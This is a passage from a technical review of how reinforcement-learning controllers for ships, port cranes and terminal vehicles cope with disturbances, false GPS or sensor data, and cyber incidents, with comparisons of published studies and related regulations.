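A barge carrying cargo responds differently from the empty barge its policy trained on. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Autonomous Shipping*, Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) compared how SAC and MuZero handle such changes. MuZero learns a model of how the vessel and its surroundings respond and uses it to plan ahead. Both policies learned to steer a 175-tonne vessel through simulated ports using a ranging sensor, and the researchers changed the vessel's mass or turning ability only after training.

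As the vessel's mass increased, MuZero's return fell quickly, while SAC's held steady for longer. MuZero did better with a lighter vessel. SAC still earned a decent return when the vessel turned ten times as sharply as in training, but it tolerated less change in the other direction, because a vessel that turned less sharply could not turn quickly when it needed to. Lesy and colleagues attribute SAC's tolerance to the bonus for varied actions described in the first section, which trains the policy to recover from suboptimal actions.

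The simulator is too simple to show how a loaded barge would behave. It calculates acceleration as thrust divided by mass, with no drag from the water, and calculates turning without using mass. A simulated vessel at three times its normal weight therefore accelerates more slowly but turns as easily as before. A real barge also sits deeper when loaded, which changes its drag and steering. Lesy and colleagues plan to add drag, and to try adversarial training now that they can change the vessel while a simulation runs.

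Lin and colleagues used a more realistic simulator, Virtual RobotX (VRX), which models wind, waves and lidar. Their policy uses *distributional reinforcement learning*, which estimates how likely each possible return is instead of only the average return. For example, if one action always returns 10 and another returns 12 90% of the time and −8 otherwise, both average 10. An ordinary Q-network learns the same value for each, while a distributional network also learns that the second action sometimes returns −8.

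However, this policy's network still averages the range of outcomes before choosing an action, so it does not avoid the risky option. Lin and colleagues expect the benefit to come from more accurate learning when outcomes are very uncertain, and leave risk aversion for later work.

Lin and colleagues trained the policy in a simple simulator without wind or waves but with random errors in the position, speed and size of other objects. They then tested it in VRX in an average wind of 10 metres per second. Three to five boats crossed the same small area, with up to four buoys in the way, and every boat ran the same policy. A run failed if any boat collided or took longer than 90 seconds. They did 100 runs at each of six difficulty levels and compared their policy with seven others, two of them conventional.

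Their policy generally had the highest success rate. SAC was nearly as safe, but its boats took over 40 per cent longer on average. With five boats and four buoys, the average trip lasted 22.8 seconds with the new policy and 32.4 seconds with SAC. The conventional methods failed more often than most of the learned ones, especially in crowded scenes. For each learning method, the team trained 30 policies and tested one with an average record, which makes the comparison fairer than testing the best one.

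These results apply to small, agile boats in a confined space. The software ignores lidar reflections beyond 20 metres, and two boats approaching head-on, each at its top speed of 3.3 metres per second, close that distance in three seconds, whereas a large ship needs minutes to manoeuvre. The test settings included wind and waves but no current, and the boats had perfect readings of their own motion. An earlier study by the same group included swirling currents, but with a much simpler boat and perfect perception. None of these studies tested whether a policy can distinguish a real current from a false drift in the satellite position, the problem described in the previous section.

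### Opponents that look for weaknesses

*Unmanned surface vehicle autonomous racing and obstacle avoidance* (2025) applied adversarial training to a racing boat, using adversarial obstacles on a variety of simulated tracks. Compared with ordinary deep reinforcement learning, this reduced collisions by 99.85 per cent, raised task completion by 73.75 per cent and shortened the race by about 3 per cent. The obstacles blocked the boat's path but did not falsify its sensor data. Lesy and colleagues also mention a study that used adversarial training to train a depth controller for an underwater vehicle.

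In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) search for encounters in which the current policy breaks the COLREGs, then train the policy on them. *Falsification* means looking for a case that disproves a claim, here the claim that the policy follows the rules.

The search needs a score that shows how close a ship came to breaking a rule. Müller and colleagues write the rules for giving way as a formula. Once an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the ship has a limited time to change course by at least 20 degrees and get off the collision course. The score expresses any shortfall in seconds. If the ship turned only 10 of the required 20 degrees and can turn at most 0.86 degrees per second, it was 10 ÷ 0.86 = 11.6 seconds short, and that part of the score is −11.6. A negative overall score means the ship broke the rule.

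Each round of training then works as follows:

1. Place the two ships and the goal at random.
2. Run the current policy against a planned series of manoeuvres by the other ship, and calculate the score.
3. Alter the manoeuvres to lower the score, and stop after a violation or 320 attempts.
4. Add the result to a pool of up to 1,024 scenarios, and train the policy on random picks from the pool.

The other ship has to follow the collision rules, so the search cannot simply make it ram the policy's ship. The search also needs no second network, unlike most of the adversaries used for driving.

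Müller and colleagues tried three search methods and trained ten policies with each. They tested the policies on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 difficult ones from the pools. The table gives percentages of all runs, except in the second row, which counts only runs where a rule for giving way applied.

| Measure | Random scenarios, ordinary training | Random scenarios, falsification | Difficult scenarios, ordinary training | Difficult scenarios, falsification |
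|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for giving way applied | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 | 66.1 | 47.1–49.8 |
| The ship followed it | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |
| The ship broke a rule, all runs | 4.3 | 3.4–3.7 | 42.4 | 13.2–13.3 |
| The ship reached its goal | 75.1 | 44.3–46.7 | 26–31 | 26–31 |

In difficult encounters, the new training doubled the rate at which ships gave way properly. In random traffic, the gain is much smaller than it appears in the second row. Ships with the new training got into more encounters where they had to give way, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to about 3.5. The share of runs that reached the goal fell by around 30 percentage points.

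Part of that fall may come from the time limit. A run lasts 20 minutes, but the goal is about 10 kilometres away, a trip of 22 minutes at the starting speed of 7.5 metres per second. The ship therefore has to speed up even on a straight course, and a wide evasive turn can easily make it late. On a real voyage, arriving a few minutes late would matter far less. Repeating the tests with a longer limit would show whether the ships were merely late or had stopped making progress.

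The difficult scenarios came from the pools used to train the falsification-trained policies, so those policies had an advantage. Most also targeted earlier versions of the policies. A new search against each finished policy would be a harder test, as the Go experiments showed.

### A filter built from the collision rules

A policy that breaks the rules in 4 per cent of runs needs something to stop it. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a safety filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, a technique called *action masking*. At each decision, the software does the following:

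1. It works out from the positions, courses and speeds of the two ships which rule applies.
2. If no rule applies, it allows every normal combination of acceleration and turning rate.
3. If the ship has to keep its course and speed, it allows only that action.
4. If the ship has to give way, it simulates possible manoeuvres, each starting with a turn of at least 20 degrees, and allows only those that would satisfy the rule.
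5. If the other ship fails to do its part and a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over.

To detect an emergency, the software calculates every position the other ship could reach within three minutes, given a maximum speed and acceleration. This is the reachable-set method described earlier for cars, with a longer horizon.

Krasowski and Althoff trained PPO policies for a 175-metre container ship, with and without the filter. They tested ten policies of each kind on about 600 constructed encounters and 49 from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast.

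| Training | Filter in use | Reached goal, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Reached goal, recorded | Collisions, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for following the rules | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| Reward for following the rules | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Reward for following the rules | Yes, but only after training | 47.6% | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
| Reward and filter | Yes | 86.3% | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

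Rewarding the policy for following the rules barely reduced collisions, while the filter eliminated them. The filter also has to be part of the training. When the researchers added it afterwards, the share of ships that reached their goal in the constructed encounters fell by almost half, probably because the filter led the policies into situations that had been rare in training.

The constructed encounters provide stronger evidence than the recorded traffic. Without the filter, the ten policies collided in 2.85 per cent of about 6,000 constructed runs, or roughly 170 times. In the recorded traffic, they collided without the filter in 0.41 per cent of 490 runs, which is only two collisions. Even if the filter had no effect, there would have been a 13 per cent chance of seeing no collisions with it in that traffic.

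The proof covers compliance with the rules as Krasowski and Althoff formalised them, but the absence of collisions is only an experimental result. The proof assumes open water without fixed obstacles, exactly two ships under engine power, and an own ship that moves as a simple model predicts, without wind or current. Most importantly for security, it assumes that the other ship's state is known "without measurement errors".

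A false position therefore removes the guarantee and can make the filter block manoeuvres the ship needs. If a false AIS position reverses the two ships' roles, the filter may classify the policy's ship as the one that must keep its course and speed when it actually has to give way, and then block every other action. A policy that also received radar data might have learned to turn, but the filter would prevent the turn until the emergency controller took over, and that controller relies on the same false position.

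Small errors can be enough. The filter recognises a head-on meeting with a tolerance of 5 degrees, and the 300-metre AIS error in the previous section's example shifted a ship's bearing by 4.6 degrees. Large errors can also defeat the emergency check. The filter assumes the other ship can accelerate by at most 0.045 metres per second squared, so after three minutes the ship can be at most ½ × 0.045 × 180² = 729 metres from where a steady course would take it. An error of 1,704 metres, like Rosco Poplar's, could put the real ship far outside the region the filter checks.

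A designer could start the calculation from a region that contains every possible true position. With an error of up to 100 metres, the region to avoid would grow by 100 metres on each side, much like the wider margins for cars. That would fix the emergency check but not the choice of rule. Near a boundary between rules, the ship would have to turn for some of the possible positions and hold its course for others, and it could not do both.

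Traffic with more than two ships raises a similar conflict even when all the data are true. A ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, and the COLREGs do not specify which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that regulators have to fill this gap before anyone can prove compliance in such traffic.

Lin and colleagues instead let the learned policy determine how the boats manoeuvre. In one of their runs, four buoys formed a narrow passage, and the boats went through in order of arrival, except for one that took a detour to save time. This worked well in that run, but another crew would find such behaviour harder to predict, and nobody can check it against a written rule. A practical design might use the strict filter on the open sea and hand over to a person, or to a more cautious mode, when several ships meet.

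### False satellite positions

Ding, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance*, tested a learned ship controller against GPS spoofing. The policy observes nearby vessels and steers according to the COLREGs, in encounters modelled on the Imazu problems, a standard set of ship meetings. As a defence, the system compares the GPS position with one from an *inertial navigation system* (INS), which tracks the ship's movement by adding up its measured acceleration and turning. Any disagreement between the two positions lowers the reward.

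Ding and colleagues report that the ships kept to safe paths and avoided collisions during the attacks. This is an encouraging first demonstration, but the abstract has no collision rates, baselines or mention of an attacker who adapts to the INS check, so the result can't be ranked against the driving defences.

A stronger test of the design would have to show how the penalty helps. A reward acts only during training, and it can teach a policy to change only what its actions influence. Steering does not change the difference between the GPS and INS positions, so for the training to work, the policy must receive that difference as an input or be able to choose which position to use.

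The check may also miss a slow false drift in the GPS position, which an attacker who knew about the check would choose. An INS receives no signal from outside, so nobody can spoof it by radio, but its errors build up, as those of a car's virtual sensor do. With an acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the INS position is wrong by 180 metres after ten minutes and 720 metres after twenty. A false GPS drift of 0.5 metres per second reaches 300 and 600 metres at the same times. The attack can therefore be detected after ten minutes, but after twenty the INS error alone could explain the disagreement. Many ships regularly correct the INS with GPS to prevent this build-up, but a slow false drift would then shift both positions together.

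*Towards COLREGs-aware ship collision avoidance with multi-agent PPO-LSTM in maritime IoT* (July 2026), a later paper by the same group (Ding, Meng and colleagues), trains controllers for several large tankers together and tests them in the Imazu encounters and a narrow waterway based on a chart of Zhanjiang Bay. Its method had higher success rates and fewer rule violations than two other learned methods and a conventional one. The tests include fixed delays in the messages between ships, but the abstract doesn't mention false data.

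Two other recent papers are less relevant than they sound. *Cyber-attacks* (2026) covers a wide range of attacks on ship navigation, including false GPS and INS data, manipulated sonar, and interference with depth control and the autopilot. Its defence compares data from several sources and estimates the ship's state with standard methods such as Kalman filters. In simulation, it cut the error by over 99 per cent in most subsystems. A learned policy could benefit from the cleaned data, but the results cover navigation errors, not how a policy steers with the error that remains.

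*A Robust Defense Mechanism Against Adversarial Attacks in Maritime Autonomous Ship* (Ingle, Patil and Pawale, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with a generative model. It appears to defend a classifier, although its title suggests a defended ship, and it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the boundaries between classes. Its main results are an accuracy of 87 per cent and a "robustness" of 20.5 per cent on the Singapore Maritime Dataset, neither of which measures steering or collisions. The comparison is confusing because it lists FGSM, a well-known attack method, as a rival defence with an accuracy of 85.8 per cent.

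### From the simulator to the water

The experiments with learned controllers compare as follows.

| Study | Disturbance | Attacker | Simulated vessel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Random lidar noise | None | Container ship, one fixed obstacle | Within limits up to 132% beyond the trained variance with the variance as an input, 76% without |
| Lee and Kim | Random lidar noise | None | Container ship | On route up to 112% beyond the trained variance, or 5,668% with the input set to zero |
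| Lesy and colleagues | Changed mass and turning ability | None | Inland vessel in ports | SAC tolerated more added mass than MuZero |
| Lin and colleagues | Wind, waves, lidar errors | None | Three to five small boats | Highest success rate overall, with SAC about as safe but over 40% slower |
| *Unmanned surface vehicle autonomous racing and obstacle avoidance* | Obstacles in the boat's path | Adversarial obstacles | Racing boat | 99.85% fewer collisions |
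| Müller and colleagues | Another ship's manoeuvres | Search that adapts to the policy during training | Two ships on the open sea | Gave way properly in at least 71.7% of difficult encounters, up from 35.9% |
| Krasowski and Althoff | Dangerous encounters | None | Container ship and one other | No collisions with the filter, about 3% without |
| Ding and colleagues | False GPS position | Spoofer, no adaptation described | Several ships in standard encounters | Avoided collisions |

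Of these experiments, Krasowski and Althoff's tests on recorded traffic come closest to real conditions, but even in those the other ship followed its recorded track whatever the policy did. Both they and Müller and colleagues name real-world tests as a next step. Lin and colleagues plan trials with lidar, GPS and motion sensors on board. Lesy and colleagues also want to move to a real boat, which they say still requires installing a suitable computer, converting the sensor data into the form the policy was trained on, and translating the policy's actions into rudder and engine commands.

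Researchers have already tested conventional planners on the water. Lin and colleagues cite field experiments in which one autonomous boat avoided vessels that people drove or that followed set tracks. Krasowski and Althoff cite another experiment, with two other vessels, that used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly calculates the best series of commands for the next stretch of time. Those planners would make a useful baseline for a learned policy on the same boat, since they were sometimes nearly as fast as learned policies in the simulated tests.

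The first trials of a defended policy will probably use small boats, and their results will need careful scaling. If a 5-metre boat is an exact model of a 175-metre ship, the usual rule for scale models of ships implies that it responds faster by the square root of 35, or about six times, so it can recover from an error that would put the ship aground. Satellite errors, however, do not shrink with the boat. A position error of 10 metres is two boat lengths, equivalent to 350 metres for the ship. Testers would therefore have to divide the false position offsets by 35 and shorten the attack by a factor of about six. A false drift of 0.5 metres per second for ten minutes on the ship becomes about 0.08 metres per second for about 100 seconds on the boat.

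## Port cranes and terminal vehicles

When a container ship berths, ship-to-shore cranes on the quay unload it. Each crane has a trolley that runs along a boom over the ship, with the container hanging from cables below. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs), trucks or straddle carriers (which hold a container between their legs) then take the container to the yard, where yard cranes stack it. The vehicles drive slowly in a fenced area, so driving there is easier for a learned controller than driving on a public road. The cranes are harder to control because the load keeps swinging after the crane stops.

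### How a terminal controls its machines

A terminal operating system tracks every container and sends the orders to move them. On the crane, programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers, turn these orders into commands for the motors. The US Maritime Administration (MARAD) advisory *Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026) describes the rest of a crane's network, which includes cameras, links to the port's other systems and a remote management system. Depending on the crane's configuration, someone may be able to operate, service or reprogram the crane remotely.

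Ship-to-shore cranes and straddle carriers need positions accurate to centimetres for automatic control, according to Scott in *Protecting position in critical operations*. Many of these machines get their positions from satellite navigation, so a terminal has some of the same weaknesses as a ship but can tolerate only much smaller position errors.

### Learned motion and learned scheduling

A learned policy in a port can control a machine's motion or assign jobs to machines. Motion policies act several times a second, and their mistakes cause swinging loads and collisions. Mistakes in scheduling, where the policy acts much less often, mostly cause delays.

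In *A hierarchical reinforcement learning approach for real-time berth allocation*, Jo and Moon (2025) trained a scheduling policy that assigns berths and quay cranes when ships' arrival times are uncertain. *PortAgent* (2025) uses a large language model to dispatch vehicles.

A search of research papers, official documents and trade news up to late 2026 found no working terminal that uses deep reinforcement learning for either purpose. Terminals may use it without saying so publicly, so this is only weak evidence that none do. *Learning Time-Optimal Control of Gantry Cranes* (Zhong, Nikovski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice that involves no learning, in which the crane moves the trolley above the target and waits for gravity to settle the load.

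### A container on a 20-metre cable

A hanging container is a pendulum, and for modest swings its period depends only on the length of the cable:

period = 2π × √(length ÷ gravity) = 2π × √(20 ÷ 9.81) = 9.0 seconds

A controller can damp the load's swing by accelerating the trolley in the direction the load is moving. If the angle readings arrive late, the share of the damping that remains is cos(2π × delay ÷ swing period).

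| Age of the angle reading | Effect on a 20-metre cable |
|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 99% of the damping remains |
| 1 s | 76% remains |
| 2.25 s, a quarter of a swing | No damping |
| 4.5 s, half a swing | The controller increases the swing as strongly as it should reduce it |

If a single false angle reading makes the trolley accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the load swings by only about 7 centimetres. An attacker therefore has to falsify the angle for seconds rather than milliseconds, which gives a detector time to respond. A small constant error matters more when the crane sets the container down, because a 1-degree error misplaces the load by 35 centimetres.

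Both the size and the timing of errors matter. If a constant error makes the trolley accelerate at 0.1 metres per second squared, the load swings out by at most 41 centimetres. If the acceleration reverses with every half-swing, each reversal adds another 41 centimetres, and the load swings by about 4 metres after 45 seconds. If it reverses at random, the swing would typically reach 1.3 metres in that time. Random noise is therefore a weak test for cranes, for the same reason as for cars. However, a crane driver or a second sensor can easily notice a swing that grows over 45 seconds.

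### Crane controllers in simulation and on test rigs

Zhong and colleagues trained a policy with SAC to move a simulated crane's load to a target as fast as possible. The load weighed 1 kilogram and hung on a 0.3-metre cable, and the policy received the true position, speed and angle. Over 24 test moves, the policy averaged 1.99 seconds per move. A standard fixed formula, the linear-quadratic regulator, averaged 2.50 seconds, hence the reported saving of "up to 20%". A method that plans each move separately averaged 2.07 seconds, 4 per cent longer than the policy, but needed about 16 seconds of calculation first.

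The test counted a move as finished once the trolley and the load had both stayed within 10 centimetres of the target for a second. With such a short cable, a load still swinging 19 degrees to each side could pass. At the same angle on a 20-metre cable, the load would swing 6.7 metres to each side, so the policy would need to meet a much stricter target before it could set down a container.

Later studies mostly keep a conventional controller and let the policy add a limited correction, a method called *residual reinforcement learning*. In *Adaptive Hybrid Control for Bridge Cranes Under Model Mismatch and Wind Disturbance* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Maritime University trained the correction with TD3. The conventional controller assumed a 1-kilogram load, but the simulated load had a different mass and wind pushed it. The correction cut the final position error from 17.8 to 6.2 centimetres.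 In 500 random runs, the load never swung by more than 6.74 degrees, within the 7-degree limit.

At least in the direct comparison, the conventional part also kept the swing within the limit without the policy's correction, so the policy's contribution was accuracy. The conventional part limits the swing by reducing the trolley's acceleration as the measured angle grows. If a false reading made the angle look small, the trolley would keep accelerating. The study did not test false readings or use a physical crane.

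In *SwingRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when angle data arrive late or not at all. In their test, a construction task, a robot lowers a 6-kilogram block on four half-metre cables until sockets in the block fit over four upright steel pins. Cameras film the block. When a frame is late or missing, a learned model predicts the block's current position from the last frame and the commands sent since. A policy trained with PPO then corrects a conventional anti-swing controller.

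The table gives the percentage of 256 simulated runs in which the block settled on the pins without touching them too early. Each row includes the difficulties of the row above and adds more.

| Conditions | PID and MPC | Conventional part of SwingRL alone | Learned correction without prediction | SwingRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied loads and cables | 0 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 96.9 |
| Wind of 2–5 m/s | 0 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 89.8 |
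| Late, noisy and missing frames | 0 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 89.8 |
| Wind of 4–8 m/s | 0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 69.5 |

PID is the standard feedback formula in industry, and MPC is model predictive control. The conventional part of SwingRL had a success rate of 64.8 per cent by itself when the data were good, so the zeros for PID and MPC don't show that conventional control is hopeless. With poor data, most of SwingRL's advantage came from its prediction. In a separate test with strong wind, a delay of 0.2 seconds and half the frames missing, switching off the prediction cut the success rate from 69.5 to 3.1 per cent.

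On a physical rig with a blower for wind, SwingRL succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 16 without the prediction. When the team deliberately dropped half the frames, it succeeded in 15 runs with the prediction and 12 without. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Late frames would be easier to handle on a full-size crane because its load swings more slowly. A delay of 0.2 seconds is 14 per cent of a swing on the rig but only 2 per cent on a 20-metre cable.

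This defence suits an attacker who blocks the camera data, but not one who falsifies it. Each new frame replaces the prediction, so a false frame would replace it too. A simple addition would be to compare each frame with the prediction before using it, as the residual tests for cars do. Wang and colleagues did not include an attacker, and they state that their limits on the policy's actions do not formally guarantee safety.

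Other teams have moved from simulation to hardware. *Zero-Shot Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for Tower Crane System* (2023) reports a successful transfer to a physical tower-crane system. In *Reinforcement Learning Strategy-Based Adaptive Tracking Control for Underactuated Dual Ship-Mounted Cranes*, Wu, Zhang and Qian (2024) ran hardware experiments with a pair of cranes of the type mounted on ships. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Waste-Container Lifting Using Large-Scale Cranes with Underactuated Tools* (2026) applies the correction method to large cranes that lift waste containers. In *Integrating model predictive control with deep learning for sway reduction*, Dang, Do and colleagues (2025) study ship-to-shore cranes but do not use reinforcement learning. The search found no test of a reinforcement-learning policy on a full-size port crane.

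### Routing the vehicles

A fleet of AGVs has to share lanes without collisions or deadlocks. *HiRAD* (2026), which presents a system for routing large fleets, describes how reinforcement learning can treat this as a grid problem. Each vehicle receives a small map of the surrounding squares, with 1 for an obstacle and 0 for a free square. It also receives the distance to its destination across the grid, up the grid and in a straight line.

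A false position can corrupt all these inputs together. If each square is 10 metres wide and the reported position is 20 metres off, the destination appears two squares from its true place. If the small map comes from a central computer that uses the same false position, its obstacles are also displaced by two squares, so the inputs still agree. The straight-line distance can't reveal the error, because the software calculates it from the other two numbers. A map from the vehicle's own lidar would reveal it.

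The search covered sway control, vehicle routing, terminal scheduling and crane control under false data, and found no study in which an attacker altered the inputs of a crane or terminal vehicle controlled by reinforcement learning. In *A Novel Separation Principle-Based Stabilization for 6-Dof Overhead Crane*, Kim, Do and colleagues (2023) studied injected false data, but with a conventional controller. For vehicles, the nearest work is a multi-agent path-finding study that was not set in a port, described in the section on certified bounds.

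### What has stopped ports

In the best-documented stoppages, machines stood idle because data or orders did not arrive. On 4 July 2023, ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, disabled the system that controls Nagoya's container terminals. The port authority confirmed the cause in a notice, according to Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* (2023). Five terminals stopped loading and unloading containers, SecurityWeek reported. Work resumed on the evening of 6 July, about two and a half days after the attack, according to Ship Technology's *Busy Japanese port hit by cyberattack*. Making the cranes' control policies robust to all false angle readings would not have prevented this stoppage.

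The 2023 attack on DP World, which runs four large Australian ports, shows how separate a port's systems can be. The company shut down its network to contain the intrusion, and about 30,000 containers were stuck in port. At Fremantle, its cranes kept loading and unloading ships while trucks could not enter or leave, according to Dark Reading's *Australian Ports Resume Operation After Crippling Cyber Disruption*.

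Attacks in 2026 followed the same pattern. In March, ransomware hit servers that manage cargo traffic at the port of Vigo in Spain, and the port kept working on paper, as reported in CNews' *«Цифра» дала сбой* (2026). In August, an attack on the IT system of North Carolina's ports made their gates open late, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina’s Three Ports*.

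Interference with satellite navigation disrupted a major port on the US east coast for seven hours in 2014. A Coast Guard official explained that cranes cannot find the containers without data on their own position, according to RNT Foundation's *GPS Disruption Halts Ports, Endangers Ships* (2015). In Israel, a source at one of the affected ports told the press that crane workers at Haifa and Ashdod had to switch to manual operation during GPS problems (account repeated in iHLS's *Israeli Ports Confronting GPS Jamming*).

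The cause is clearer at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Monitoring equipment that a company placed at container terminals there recorded several cases of deliberate GPS interference and one accidental case, according to RNT Foundation's *LA / Long Beach Port GPS Jamming Story* (2026). The company sells such equipment and supports the foundation, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Radio remote controls are the only weakness here that lets an attacker move the machine directly. Trend Micro (2019), a security company, showed that an attacker could remotely take control of cranes and other industrial machines or imitate a malfunction. According to ENR's *Study Finds Cranes Vulnerable to Hacking*, the signals had no encryption and all 17 brands tested were vulnerable, though Trend Micro's release mentions products from seven vendors. These were researchers' demonstrations at work sites,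 not attacks on ports. A robust policy does not protect against this either, because the false command does not pass through it.

There is less evidence for fears about cranes from the Chinese manufacturer ZPMC. ZPMC has an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of the world market, so a flaw in its cranes would affect many ports. MARAD's *Study of Cybersecurity and National Security Threats* (2024) reports that Coast Guard teams examined more than 92 of these cranes in US ports and found no weakness unique to foreign cranes. None of the officials and experts consulted knew of anyone exploiting one at a US port. The teams mostly found ordinary faults in port systems generally, such as poor passwords and outdated software.

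### Which road defences fit

Terminal vehicles can use most of the defences developed for cars. A loaded vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared stops in about 8.3 metres. Stopping is usually safe in a fenced lane with no driver behind, so a safety filter can use a wide margin. Checking the vehicle's position against independent references also works well, because the terminal can install its own. Scott suggests optical systems, radio tags or local radio positioning for this, since the land-based backup for ships, eLoran, is not accurate enough to control these machines.

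An attacker who wants to halt the terminal succeeds if every vehicle stops. False alarms also become more frequent as a fleet grows. A detector that mistakenly stops a given vehicle once every 28 hours, like the three-alarm rule for cars, would stop one of 50 terminal vehicles about every 34 minutes, and each stop might block a lane. A better fallback would let vehicles continue slowly using lidar and ground markers, and stop only those whose remaining sensors disagree.

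A motion model is more useful for a crane than for a car, whose calculated position soon drifts from the true one. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the crane's calculated swing off by at most 41 centimetres, however long the error lasts, because gravity keeps pulling the load back. The crane can therefore keep checking its angle sensor against the model for a long time. Wind is the main difficulty, because gusts can build up a real swing that the model does not predict.

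An emergency stop is a poor fallback for a moving crane. Cutting the power normally applies the brakes, which stop the trolley but not the suspended load. If the trolley is moving at 3 metres per second and stops instantly, a load on a 20-metre cable swings out by 4.3 metres and keeps swinging.

Slowing down evenly over one full period of the load's swing works much better. The trolley stops in 9 seconds and about 13 metres, and the load swings by no more than 1.4 metres, then hangs still. This manoeuvre needs the cable length and the trolley's speed but not the swing angle, so a false angle reading cannot disrupt it. If the cable is really 15 metres long, the load is left swinging by only half a metre. The calculation assumes that the load was hanging straight at the start, with no wind and enough free track ahead. After stopping, the crane should hold the load at a safe height until a person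 has checked it.

The stop command also needs a path the attacker cannot reach. In Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, researchers switched a machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. A crane should therefore stay stopped until someone resets it by hand on the crane.

### Port cyber rules

The US Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025) sets binding cybersecurity requirements for US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities and the port facilities that fall under US maritime security law. It took effect on 16 July 2025, and operators have had to report cyber incidents since then. Staff had to complete training by 12 January 2026. By 16 July 2027, operators must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a plan for approval.

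The US Coast Guard (2024) announced a directive that sets extra requirements for Chinese-made ship-to-shore cranes, but did not publish it because its contents are sensitive. MARAD's 2026 advisory, which was due to expire on 21 October, gives some idea of the protection expected. It advises owners to separate the crane's network from the rest of the port, check the PLC programs regularly and have suppliers install updates in person where possible.

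The advisory also tells owners to keep PLCs and motor drives on a different part of the network from "non-critical" equipment such as cameras. A policy like SwingRL uses cameras to measure the load's position, so a terminal that installed one would have to treat those cameras as critical and protect them as part of the control system.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive covers port authorities and companies that operate equipment in ports. They must manage their cyber risks and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is more relevant to false sensor data. It requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, where the risks warrant it. A manufacturer could help show that a learned crane controller meets this requirement by testing it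 with false angle readings synchronized with the load's swing.
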